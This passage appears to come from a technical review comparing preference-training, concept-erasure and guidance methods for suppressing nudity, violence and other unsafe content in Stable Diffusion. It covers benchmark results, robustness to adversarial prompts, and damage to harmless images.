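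The final reward $r(x_0, c)$ for the image $x_0$ and prompt $c$ combines both parts on a common scale. Training treats each denoising step as a decision and changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

The method makes steps that lead to high-reward images more likely. It also corrects for the images having come from a slightly earlier version of the model, and limits the size of each update.

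Han and Li found that this alone removed nudity slowly, so they also changed the cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, and short prompts occupy only the first few. ForceForget trains LoRAs on the key and value matrices for the first 73 positions and a separate layer, the safe adapter, for the last four. The adapter learns to draw attention away from unsafe words without altering those words' vectors. When Han and Li applied the adapter to the first positions instead, the model followed harmless prompts less well.

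Both rewards contributed. After 50 rounds of training with only the safety reward, 96% of images from I2P's sexual prompts contained no nudity, but the CLIPScore on harmless captions had fallen to 29.84. With only the alignment reward, the figures were 94% and 31.01. Training with both for 60 rounds gave 98% and 30.79.

However, the outcome depended heavily on the weights. Counting the pornography score once instead of twice reduced the share of images without nudity from 98% to 83%. Doubling the weight of the whole safety reward reduced that share to 82%, although one would expect it to strengthen the erasure. Han and Li tested only a few settings for a fixed number of rounds, so some of these runs may have improved with more rounds. A developer would still have to tune the weights again for another concept.

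ForceForget combines features of preference training and concept erasure. Like ESD, it starts with the name of a concept, and like UCE, it changes how cross-attention processes text. But its training signal is a judgement of finished images, as in preference training. Its results therefore can't show whether preference training or erasure works better.

The method also depends on its classifier, which recognises only a limited range of content. If it misses an unsafe picture, that picture gets a good score and the model learns to generate more like it. Han and Li note that their reward has the same strength for every unsafe prompt, which may be too strong for mild prompts and too weak for severe ones. Some harmless images were also lower in quality, and Han and Li warn that reinforcement learning can push a model towards cartoon-like pictures.

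## Which approach suppresses the most unsafe content

No approach comes first in every test. Preference training leads in the broad comparisons that its developers ran. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at full strength leads in the largest test by researchers who were not testing a method of their own, but that test did not include preference training. Erasure does well on nudity and less well on most other harms. The size of each lead depends on how much information each method received and how much damage to other images the researchers accepted.

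### AlignGuard against guidance and erasure

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the three approaches, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured the inappropriate probability (IP) on I2P, Unsafe Diffusion and the test prompts of their own dataset, CoProV2.

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
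| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

(The paper's text gives AlignGuard's I2P score as 0.08, which is the value its table lists for the larger model SDXL.)

AlignGuard has the lowest IP on all three sets, but it has an advantage on CoProV2, because that set's training and test prompts cover the same 723 concepts and the same language model wrote both. Its IP there is less than a third of ESD-u's. On Unsafe Diffusion, which uses human-written prompts, the gap is smaller, with AlignGuard at 0.16 and ESD-u at 0.21.

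The other methods also received far less information about what to suppress. AlignGuard learned from 15,690 pairs of images and their prompts, while SLD, ESD-u and UCE received only the names of the seven harm categories, such as "hate" and "harassment". These words hardly describe a picture, so they give a method little to steer away from. When Chen and colleagues generated images from candidate keywords, they found that a prompt about discrimination might produce only a person's face, with nothing discriminatory in it.

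SLD ran at its Medium setting. In its developers' own test, the Max setting let through about half as much unsafe content as Medium. So at Max, SLD would probably have come close to AlignGuard's 0.11 on I2P, but with more damage to harmless images.

Some of AlignGuard's lead comes from training seven LoRAs and merging them. The single LoRA trained on all the pairs scored an IP between 0.16 and 0.22, only modestly better than the 0.22 of ESD-u, which was trained on seven words.

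AlignGuard's score may also be unstable, since it moved between 0.07 and 0.17 as the training set grew, without falling steadily. It might vary by several hundredths between training runs even with the same amount of data. Liu and colleagues report only one value for each amount of data, so their results can't separate the effect of the data from chance.

AlignGuard also works on other models. On CoProV2 it lowered the IP from 0.51 to 0.12 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 on SDXL. Liu and colleagues did not run the other methods on these models.

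### The same 723 concepts for every method

Liu and colleagues also gave SLD, ESD-u and UCE the names of all 723 concepts to test whether seven names were too few. The next table shows the IP on CoProV2 and the quality of images generated from harmless COCO captions.

| Method | Names supplied | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | – | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 | 0.27 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
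| SLD | 723 | 0.28 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 7 | 0.22 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD-u | 723 | 0.10 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 | 0.33 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE | 723 | 0.02 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 723, with prompts and images | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

UCE scores as the safest method here on IP, but its CLIPScore of 3.06 means that its images have almost nothing to do with their prompts. The detectors flag exposed genitals and disturbing scenes, so a blur or a patch of coloured noise counts as safe.

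Even that result is unreliable. The same collapsed UCE model had an IP of 0.25 on I2P, not far below the 0.30 it had with seven names. Detectors trained on recognisable pictures may respond arbitrarily to broken ones, so neither figure is a reliable measure of safety.

The formula behind UCE suggests why it collapsed. Each text vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 numbers. If the 723 names pointed in independent directions, only 45 would remain in which the edited matrices could work as before. Real names overlap, which leaves more directions free, but the list includes everyday words such as "knife" and "cut" that also occur in harmless prompts. UCE's developers had seen image quality collapse after erasing several hundred artists. ESD-u has no such built-in limit, but its training target does nothing to protect other content, and each additional name moves the same layers further from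 their original state.

SLD stayed stable because it does not change the model's weights, but the longer list did not improve its suppression. The text encoder has a limit of 77 tokens, so SLD may have used only a small part of the list.

Low scores are also hard to compare when the model works properly. AlignGuard's 0.07 is barely above the 0.06 for harmless COCO captions, so most of the images flagged as unsafe could be false alarms. Subtracting 0.06 from every score would not correct for this, because the false-alarm rate depends on the prompts. For example, AlignGuard with rank-8 LoRAs scored 0.03 on CoProV2, half the score for harmless captions.

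### A test by researchers without a competing method

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of which they had developed. They gave every text-based method the same 14 keywords, including "nudity", "weapons", "blood" and "distorted face", and trained the image-based methods on 600 pictures generated from those keywords. They also targeted nudity, violence and horror separately, using four or five keywords per category for the text-based methods and 200 images per category for the image-based ones.

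The table shows the erasure proportion on I2P prompts, in percent. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. SalUn uses unsafe images to find the weights most involved in a concept, then retrains those weights to link the concept with safe images.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 97.0 | 99.4 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
| SLD Strong | 91.0 | 96.8 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
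| Negative prompt | 83.1 | 94.5 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.1 | 94.2 | 44.7 | 70.5 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 76.1 | 35.9 | 62.2 |
| SLD Medium | 67.2 | 87.6 | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| UCE | 64.6 | 65.4 | 5.1 | 23.3 |
| ESD-u | 64.0 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

SLD Max suppressed the most unsafe content in every column, and guidance generally worked more evenly across the three themes than erasure did. Horror was the hardest theme for methods that change the weights. Chen and colleagues say this is because horror depends on mood as much as on particular objects. One image-based method, MACE, produced about 15% more horror images than the unaltered model.

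The results for ESD-u vary widely between studies. It removed 64% of the nude images when nudity was the only target, but 6% of the unsafe images when Chen and colleagues gave it all 14 keywords. They attribute the drop to training settings that suit one concept but not another. ESD's developers had erased 20 unsafe terms together and reduced the IP by 35% to 69%, depending on the I2P category. Liu and colleagues' figures for ESD-u with seven names amount to a 31% reduction. All three teams used I2P prompts, so the differences must come mainly from the settings and the detectors.

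The detector may also have favoured guidance, because Chen and colleagues asked the vision-language model about each image using the same keywords that SLD steers away from. A method that had learned a broader concept of violence from images would not score better for removing content those keywords don't cover.

Strong suppression came with worse results on ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues tested the models with all three themes suppressed on 10,000 COCO captions and obtained these results. The first column is the erasure proportion over all four unsafe prompt sets.

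| Method | Unsafe images removed (%) | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 91.8 | 33.43 | 23.75 |
| SLD Strong | 80.2 | 27.72 | 24.66 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7 | 26.32 | 25.05 |
| SLD Medium | 58.4 | 24.02 | 25.47 |
| MACE | 33.5 | 51.24 | 16.39 |
| ESD-u | 5.4 | 17.77 | 24.70 |

ESD-u had the best FID of all 13 methods but removed almost no unsafe content. MACE damaged harmless images far more than SLD Max did and suppressed much less unsafe content, so more damage does not always bring more suppression. SLD Max ranked first and shows no sign of a collapse like UCE's, but its ranking is less impressive than it looks because the erasure proportion does not measure how often it loses the subject of the prompt, as it did in Kil and colleagues' test.

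Chen and colleagues also checked which body parts each method removed. They scored each method by subtracting its erasure proportion for feet, armpits, bellies and other parts from its proportion for breasts, genitals and buttocks. SLD Medium scored highest, at 12 percentage points, meaning it mainly removed explicit nudity. SalUn scored −6.4 because it removed ordinary body parts more readily than explicit ones. The researchers suggest that training on unsafe pictures had led it to treat the whole human body as nudity.

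### Preference training on sexual content

Ruan and colleagues tested AlignGuard and their own method, SC-DPO, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with sexual prompts from two collections, I2P and NSFW-56k. The last two columns show the total number of breasts, genitals and buttocks that NudeNet found, excluding the feet, bellies and armpits that the paper also counts.

| Method | I2P: flagged images (%) | NSFW-56k: flagged images (%) | I2P: explicit body parts | NSFW-56k: explicit body parts |
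|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 31.90 | 57.05 | 210 | 992 |
| SLD Strong | 11.92 | 36.35 | 61 | 358 |
| ESD-u | 5.05 | 14.05 | 16 | 47 |
| UCE | 5.80 | 14.65 | 17 | 65 |
| RECE | 4.70 | 13.70 | 7 | 73 |
| AlignGuard | 10.53 | 19.80 | 30 | 37 |
| SC-DPO | 4.40 | 13.65 | 4 | 68 |

AlignGuard produces a higher share of flagged images than all three erasure methods, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse. SC-DPO has the lowest share, but its lead over RECE is 0.3 percentage points on one set and 0.05 on the other, which is too small to be meaningful.

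Counting only explicit body parts changes the ranking again. On NSFW-56k, AlignGuard had the fewest such detections, with 37, and SC-DPO had 68. More than 90% of all NudeNet detections in AlignGuard's images were feet, bellies and armpits, which are also visible in swimsuit photos. Whether AlignGuard suppresses nudity better or worse than erasure therefore depends partly on whether those body parts count as failures.

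To test a broader range of harms, Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from all seven I2P categories, but they left out AlignGuard. SC-DPO had the lowest overall rate of flagged images at 17.07%, followed by SLD at 20.09%, ESD-u at 21.31% and UCE at 24.15%. The unaltered model's rate was 35.49%. SC-DPO had the lowest rate in five of the seven categories. Its lead was largest on shocking images, where its rate was 11.33% and SLD's was 26.05%.

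Illegal activity was the exception, with SC-DPO's rate at 19.81%, almost twice the unaltered model's 10.18%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their training data contained too few examples of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because SLD, ESD-u and UCE did not use those data and their rates also rose, to between 11% and 16%. Perhaps the detector was reacting to something other than crime.

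SC-DPO's overall lead is also uncertain. In the main comparison, its IP was 17.07%, only three points lower than SLD's 20.09%. But in the paper's test of different safety weights, the same SC-DPO setting had an IP of 22.1% on I2P, about five points higher than in the main comparison and also higher than SLD's result. The two experiments may have used different prompts, which could explain the difference.

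SC-DPO matched harmless images to their captions as well as the unaltered model did. Both had a CLIPScore of 26.6 on COCO, compared with 26.4 for UCE and 25.7 for AlignGuard. Liu and colleagues had found AlignGuard slightly ahead of UCE on the same kind of test. In each paper, the developers' own method was best or nearly best on both quality and safety.

### Rewarding the model for safer versions of a prompt

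The reinforcement learning method in *SafeDiffusion-R1* takes its reward from HPSv2, a model similar to CLIP that turns images and texts into vectors of length one. Before training, the program averages the vectors of a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of a few unsafe ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a safety direction $v$. If a prompt's vector $z_T$ points away from that direction, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts its vector before scoring:

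$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + 0.5\,v}{\lVert z_T + 0.5\,v \rVert}$$

The reward is the dot product of the image's vector and the shifted text vector. The generator itself still receives the original prompt.

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and the prompt's vector is (−0.6, 0.8). An unsafe image that matches the prompt perfectly has the same vector, and a safe image of the same scene has (0, 1). Without the shift, the unsafe image gets a reward of 1 and the safe one 0.8. The shift changes the prompt's vector to about (−0.12, 0.99), so the rewards become 0.87 and 0.99, and the safe image now gets the higher reward. The model generates 16 images for each prompt, and training with Group Relative Policy Optimization makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

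SafeDiffusion-R1 trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones describing arrangements of objects. On the I2P prompts, one version of the method reduced the number of exposed body parts in the generated images from 646 to 15, compared with 23 for AdvUnlearn and 18 for SAeUron, an erasure method that finds and removes internal features linked to a concept. The counts for explicit body parts alone were closer: three for that version of SafeDiffusion-R1, two for AdvUnlearn and eight for SAeUron.

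The version with 15 detections, which was trained with only unsafe phrases, did poorly on other kinds of harm. The next table compares it with the version trained with both safe and unsafe phrases. The last column gives the average percentage of images that Q16 flagged in five I2P categories: harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activity.

| Method | Exposed body parts | Explicit body parts | Flagged in five categories (%) |
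|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 646 | 304 | 46.4 |
| SLD | 212 | 72 | 31.7 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 29.8 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 30.9 |
| AlignGuard | 425 | 136 | 27.9 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 15 | 3 | 35.2 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, safe and unsafe phrases | 31 | 4 | 19.2 |

The model with 15 detections had an overall rate of 33.43% across all seven categories. The 18.07% rate that the paper's abstract gives alongside those 15 detections comes from a different model.

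The overall rate of 19.82% that *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives for AlignGuard is probably too low. The paper has no AlignGuard results for hate and shocking images, and the researchers probably counted these as zero, because the other five results add up to 19.9% when divided by seven. The overall rate is also lower than each of those five results. It would put AlignGuard close behind the best version, but over the five categories AlignGuard is only slightly ahead of UCE and ESD-u. AlignGuard's nudity count comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and is not directly comparable with the others.

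The version with both kinds of phrases reduced the share of images flagged for violence from 46.3% to 17.3%, although its unsafe training prompts were all about nudity. The safe phrases may explain this, because rewarding images that look like wholesome photographs discourages blood and weapons as well as bare skin, whereas the unsafe phrases describe only sexual content.

Results for harmless images were mixed. The FID on COCO captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while UCE's was 37.41. The score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position, improved from 42.1% to 47.8%. Training on nudity prompts alone gave 44.1%, so most of the gain probably came from the 7,100 harmless training prompts, which resemble GenEval's own.

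Another reward, which only punished resemblance to unsafe prompts, lowered the average nudity score on the test prompts from 0.99 to 0.018, but the FID rose from 91 to 167 and the images lost their structure. The detector gave a nearly perfect score to a broken generator, as it did with UCE and the 723 names.

### Nudity, broad harm and an equal comparison

The methods rank differently on nudity than on a broad range of harms. In Ruan and colleagues' test, ESD-u and UCE did better than SLD Strong on sexual prompts but worse than an SLD setting on all seven categories together. In Chen and colleagues' test, both methods were about level with SLD Medium on nudity and far behind it on all three themes. AlignGuard's advantage appears on broad harm, while its results on nudity are mixed. Liu and colleagues tested an ESD-u model, trained only to remove nudity, on CoProV2's full range of harms.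 Its IP was 0.48, barely below the 0.51 without any protection.

On these figures, a developer who only wants to remove nudity has little reason to build a dataset covering hundreds of concepts. For suppressing a broad range of harmful content, the best candidates are AlignGuard, SafeDiffusion-R1 and strong SLD, but nobody has compared all three under the same conditions.

A fair comparison would have to give erasure methods AlignGuard's images as well as its concept names. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set for nudity from 20 images to 200 and then 1,000, SalUn's erasure proportion on I2P rose from 25% to 81% and then 97%, while MACE's stayed at about 65%. AlignGuard's data might therefore help some erasure methods a great deal and others not at all.

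Methods that accept only names would need to be tested with lists of several lengths, because seven names may be too few and a list of 723 destroyed two of the models. UCE should also have a list of concepts to preserve, and SLD should run at every preset. AlignGuard should also run with a single LoRA, to separate the effect of the training data from that of the merging step.

The comparison should then set each method's strength so that all of them degrade harmless images equally before measuring how much unsafe content gets through. The prompts should come from people who didn't build any of the methods. Each training run needs several repeats, since AlignGuard's scores moved by up to 0.10 when only the amount of data changed.

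## Whether suppression survives a change of wording

Someone who wants a forbidden picture can describe it in other words or use an adversarial prompt. Park and colleagues argue that erasure handles both poorly because it is tied to words. Erasing "nudity" makes the model treat that word as meaningless, but the model can still draw naked bodies when a prompt uses wording that the training didn't cover. This would explain why about half of the Eiffel Towers remained when ESD's developers erased only descriptions of the tower.

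In this view, training on images removes the visual features themselves, so no prompt can produce them. DUO and AlignGuard both report that their models resist adversarial prompts far better than models treated with erasure. Newer erasure methods cast doubt on this argument because they reach even lower rates of unsafe output without using any images.

### DUO on nudity and violence

Park and colleagues compared DUO with ESD, UCE and SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, they used prompts from two published attacks, 95 from Ring-A-Bell and 200 from SneakyPrompt. They also ran Concept Inversion, which needs the model's weights and adapts to the altered model. DUO's defence success rate was close to 90% against all three attacks, and DUO and SPM kept harmless images about equally close to the original model's. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave similar results.

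DUO's model blocked Concept Inversion but produced completely corrupted images in doing so. Park and colleagues found this attack hard to block in any other way.

The defence was weaker for violence than for nudity, and the balance between suppression and preservation shifted more sharply with $\beta$. Park and colleagues think this is because violence is a more abstract concept. The grading may also have contributed. A detector checked for four kinds of exposed body part in the nudity tests, while GPT-4o graded the violence tests by judging whether an image might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. A gloomy picture without any violence could therefore count as a failure.

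### AlignGuard on four sets of adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues applied four attacks to CoProV2's test prompts, which cover all seven categories of harm. The table gives the inappropriate probability (IP) for each attack. Its first column repeats the earlier results for the unmodified prompts.

| Method | Unmodified prompts | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | SneakyPrompt | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
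| No alignment | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard has the lowest IP throughout, but it already had most of that lead on the unmodified prompts. On three of the four sets, ESD-u's IP is within 0.01 of its IP on the unmodified prompts. MMA and P4D drew fewer unsafe images from the unaligned model than the unmodified prompts did, so they were not really a harder test.

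Ring-A-Bell is the exception. Relative to the unaligned model's IP, it raised ESD-u's IP from 43% to 64%, but AlignGuard's only from 14% to 18%. This is evidence that AlignGuard copes better with changed wording, but it comes from one attack and a comparison with one method, ESD-u, which again was trained on only the seven category names.

AlignGuard is also an imperfect test of the argument for images over words, because its loss, unlike DUO's, uses prompts as well as images.

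### Images, loss or layers

DUO differs from erasure methods in its training data, its loss and the weights it trains, so its results don't show that preference optimization is the reason it is robust. Even ESD-u, which, like DUO, doesn't train the cross-attention layers, retrains the other layers directly, while DUO trains a rank-32 LoRA.

Park and colleagues did not train on DUO's image pairs with an ordinary supervised loss, which would have isolated the effect of the preference loss. In their closest test, they reduced $\beta$ almost to zero, which removes nearly all of the restraint that the preference loss provides. The images deteriorated somewhat, and unrelated content changed. The preference loss therefore seems to help preserve harmless content, but it may have little to do with the resistance to attacks.

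SafeGen (Li et al., 2024) also learns from pairs of images, but the second image in each pair is a blurred copy of the unsafe one, and ordinary supervised training teaches the model to produce the blur. It changes only the self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information without any text input. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, credit SafeGen with high rates of nudity removal but say it also censors harmless images.

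If that is right, a method can suppress nudity regardless of the prompt without using a preference loss. Learning from images, or training layers that receive no text, may be enough. Park and colleagues argue that SafeGen's blurred targets could harm the model's general abilities. That supports using better training pairs, but again it is little evidence about robustness.

### Moving the unsafe prompts

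Ahn and Jung suspected that the text encoder places adversarial prompts in the same region of the vector space as ordinary unsafe prompts, however strange their wording. If so, moving that region should stop both kinds of prompt from producing unsafe images. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), retrains the text encoder to do this and leaves the denoising network unchanged. It uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts about sexual content.

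1. For each unsafe prompt, the program finds the safe prompt whose vector $s$ is least similar to the unsafe one.
2. It subtracts the direction of the "nudity" vector $n$ from $s$, which gives the target $t = s - a\,n/\lVert n \rVert$, where $a$ sets the strength.
3. Training turns the unsafe prompt's vector towards $t$ and keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their original directions.
4. Training also turns the vector for "nudity" itself towards that of an empty prompt.

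The subtraction is needed because even the safe vectors chosen in the first step leaned towards nudity. For example, with $n = (1, 0)$, $s = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = 1$, the target is $(-0.4, 0.8)$. Its cosine similarity to "nudity" is about −0.45, compared with 0.6 for $s$. Training with DES also changed the similarity to "nudity" from positive to negative for the vectors of adversarial prompts that were not in its training data.

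The next table shows the attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in percent. Lower is safer.

| Method | Average | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.04 | 94.93 | 98.13 | 73.93 | 45.16 |
| SLD Strong | 61.58 | 62.50 | 97.20 | 59.20 | 27.42 |
| SAFREE | 44.31 | 48.90 | 76.64 | 41.20 | 10.48 |
| UCE | 23.59 | 33.09 | 21.50 | 33.30 | 6.45 |
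| ESD | 15.40 | 26.10 | 26.17 | 8.50 | 0.81 |
| SalUn | 3.02 | 5.15 | 3.74 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.44 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.61 |
| DES | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Park and colleagues' criticism applies to UCE and ESD, which let through many of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts, but not to erasure in general. AdvUnlearn and DES, which both work on the text encoder, stop nearly all of the attacks. SalUn, which learns from images without a preference loss, stops almost as many.

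These prompts may make DES look more robust than it is, however. If their makers tuned them to the original text encoder, any large change to the encoder could stop them working. Attacks that adapt to the altered model are a stricter test. One of them, UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded against DES in 18.31% of cases, compared with 19.72% for AdvUnlearn, 24.65% for SalUn and 60.56% for ESD. DES therefore still does better than the older methods, but some wordings defeat it.

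Park and colleagues have a point here. DES makes nudity hard to generate, but the denoising network can still draw what it could before. This may make little difference for someone who can only type prompts, but anyone who has the model's files can put the original encoder back.

### Making unsafe and safe prompts indistinguishable

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), from Farashah and colleagues, also retrains only the encoder. A language model wrote 50 prompts containing nudity and five safe versions of each, making 250 pairs such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify prompts as safe or unsafe from their token vectors. The encoder learns to produce vectors from which the discriminator can't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, while a second loss term keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to the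 originals.

Farashah and colleagues derive a bound that explains why this should work. Let $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ be the probabilities that an unsafe and a safe prompt lead to a nude image. Then

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference that any classifier in a suitable class can find between the two groups of vectors. Suppose safe prompts lead to nudity in 1% of cases, and the best classifier flags 10% of the unsafe vectors and 4% of the safe ones. Unsafe prompts can then lead to nudity in at most 7% of cases. The bound holds for any collection of prompts, but training reduces the difference only for the 250 pairs. Whether it also shrinks for adversarial prompts is something only a test can show.

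To test the role of individual words, Farashah and colleagues marked the words that carried the unsafe meaning in every training prompt and aligned only those. Attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 then succeeded 11.76% of the time on average, compared with 1.14% when they aligned all the words. The encoder mixes information between words, so "woman" and "garden" also carry traces of "topless" when they appear in the same prompt. Erasing single words is too narrow, as Park and colleagues argued, but training on whole prompts largely fixes this without images.

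The main results cover two generations of Stable Diffusion. The figures are percentage attack success rates for nudity, averaged over MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.58 | 42.79 |
| SLD Strong | 82.30 | not tested |
| SAFREE | 55.58 | 25.10 |
| ESD | 32.62 | not tested |
| DES | 1.18 | 24.86 |
| TEA | 1.14 | 7.49 |

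On version 1.4, TEA and DES are effectively tied. On version 3.5, DES no longer outperforms SAFREE, and TEA clearly outperforms both.

Farashah and colleagues probably reused Ahn and Jung's figures for SAFREE, SalUn and AdvUnlearn in their version 1.4 results. All three rates for each method match those in the DES paper to two decimal places, although that paper's table is for version 1.5. For ESD, two of the rates are also the same in both papers, but the rate on MMA rose from 8.50% in the DES paper to 45.60% in the later one. The later test used a lower detection threshold for MMA, which may explain part of the increase.

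The two teams disagree most about FLUX.1. Ahn and Jung report that DES lowers the average rate over four attacks from 56.38% to 8.86%, though their abstract gives 9.47%. Farashah and colleagues found that over three attacks, DES lowers the rate from 66.24% to 31.78% and TEA lowers it to 24.51%. Most of the disagreement about DES comes from the Ring-A-Bell attack, for which Ahn and Jung report a rate of 11.21% and Farashah and colleagues report 65.82%.

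Farashah and colleagues copied TEA's encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 without training them for FLUX.1. They found that NudeNet was flagging clothed people because of bare shoulders or midriffs. A vision-language model trained to judge safety rated far fewer of TEA's images as unsafe than NudeNet did: 0.3% for MMA, 0.83% for P4D and 16.46% for Ring-A-Bell. They don't report this check for DES, so these rates don't show whether TEA or DES works better on FLUX.1.

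### Guidance under the same attacks

SLD and SAFREE did badly in both papers, but neither paper tested SLD at its Max setting. When Meng and colleagues tested SLD Max on Stable Diffusion 2.1, only 9% of adversarial prompts produced nudity. The figure was 5% for Concept Corrector, which checks the partly generated image. The prompts and model were different, so the setting alone may not explain the gap between 9% and SLD Strong's 61.58%.

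The strength setting matters, though. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) reports that SLD Strong removed 43% of the detected nude body parts under Ring-A-Bell and 48% under MMA. The Weak and Medium settings removed almost none, and under Ring-A-Bell both gave about 7% more detections than no guidance. SEGA removed about two thirds under both attacks. At moderate strength, guidance with a text list is therefore weak against adversarial prompts, but there is too little evidence to rule out stronger settings or methods that use the image.

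*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the text vectors during sampling according to a safety score. For nudity, NudeNet provides both the score and the final grading, so a good result could partly reflect images that NudeNet misjudges.

### Preference training against hardened erasure

Preference training seems to resist rewording better than the older erasure methods, but published results no longer show it ahead on nudity once developers harden erasure by realigning the text encoder. DUO blocked nearly 90% of attacks, whereas DES and TEA blocked about 99% on the early versions of Stable Diffusion. These rates come from separate experiments with different prompt sets and detection rules, so they don't prove that DES or TEA is better. They do show that a method can resist rewording without learning from images.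 This hardening may have a drawback, since *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that DES's training disturbs the structure of the text vectors.

Hardened erasure has not yet been tested on adversarial prompts for violence and other harms. Ahn and Jung trained a version of DES on more categories, and Q16 flagged only 1.88% of its images for ordinary I2P prompts in six categories, compared with 30.06% for the unaltered model. AlignGuard has better evidence because it was tested on adversarial prompts in all seven categories, although it was compared only with ESD-u in those tests.

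The main comparisons in the DES and TEA papers leave out DUO, AlignGuard and SafeGen, and the DUO and AlignGuard papers compare their methods only with older erasure methods. The missing experiment would test all five methods on the same model, with attacks that adapt to each one, and would cover violence as well as nudity. It should also include a version of DUO trained on the same image pairs and in the same layers, but with an ordinary supervised loss. If that version resisted attacks equally well, DUO's resistance would be due to the images or the choice of layers rather than to preference optimization.

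## How much harmless content is damaged

Suppressing unsafe content can also damage harmless images. A model that no longer draws blood may draw worse ketchup, because the two look alike. Image quality may drop slightly overall, or the model may produce an attractive picture that gets the request wrong, with two vases where the user asked for three. A method that avoids one of these problems can still do badly on another, so each needs its own test. The main measures are LPIPS for related concepts, FID and CLIPScore for overall quality, and TIFA for details such as the number of vases.

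### Clothed people, ketchup and jam

Park and colleagues tested how removing an unsafe concept affects harmless related ones. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated images of women and men, then removed violence and generated images of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. For each subject, they compared 128 images from the altered model with those from the original using LPIPS, where a lower value means a smaller change.

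DUO appears at a milder strength ($\beta = 500$ for nudity and 1,000 for violence) and a stronger one (250 and 500).

| Removed | Harmless subject | ESD | UCE | SPM | DUO, milder | DUO, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Woman | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Nudity | Man | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Violence | Ketchup | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Violence | Tomato sauce | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
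| Violence | Strawberry jam | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

DUO preserved look-alikes better than ESD did, and better than UCE did except for women at DUO's stronger setting. But SPM, the adapter method, changed the images less than DUO did on four of the five subjects, so the results don't fully support Park and colleagues' conclusion that DUO preserves look-alikes better than existing methods. DUO was ahead of SPM only on men, by 0.01 at its milder setting.

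With 128 images per subject, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two averages could easily be due to chance, because the values for single images vary widely, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.15 for SPM and the milder DUO setting. The gaps of 0.07 on tomato sauce and strawberry jam are too large to be due to chance.

SPM's low LPIPS values could mean that it worked precisely or that it did very little, since an unaltered model would score zero. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial prompts for nudity still succeeded 65% of the time against SPM, compared with 78% against the unprotected model. DUO blocked close to 90% of such prompts in Park and colleagues' tests. The attacks and models differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that DUO removes much more than SPM for a similar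 amount of disturbance, which is a better argument for DUO than the LPIPS table alone.

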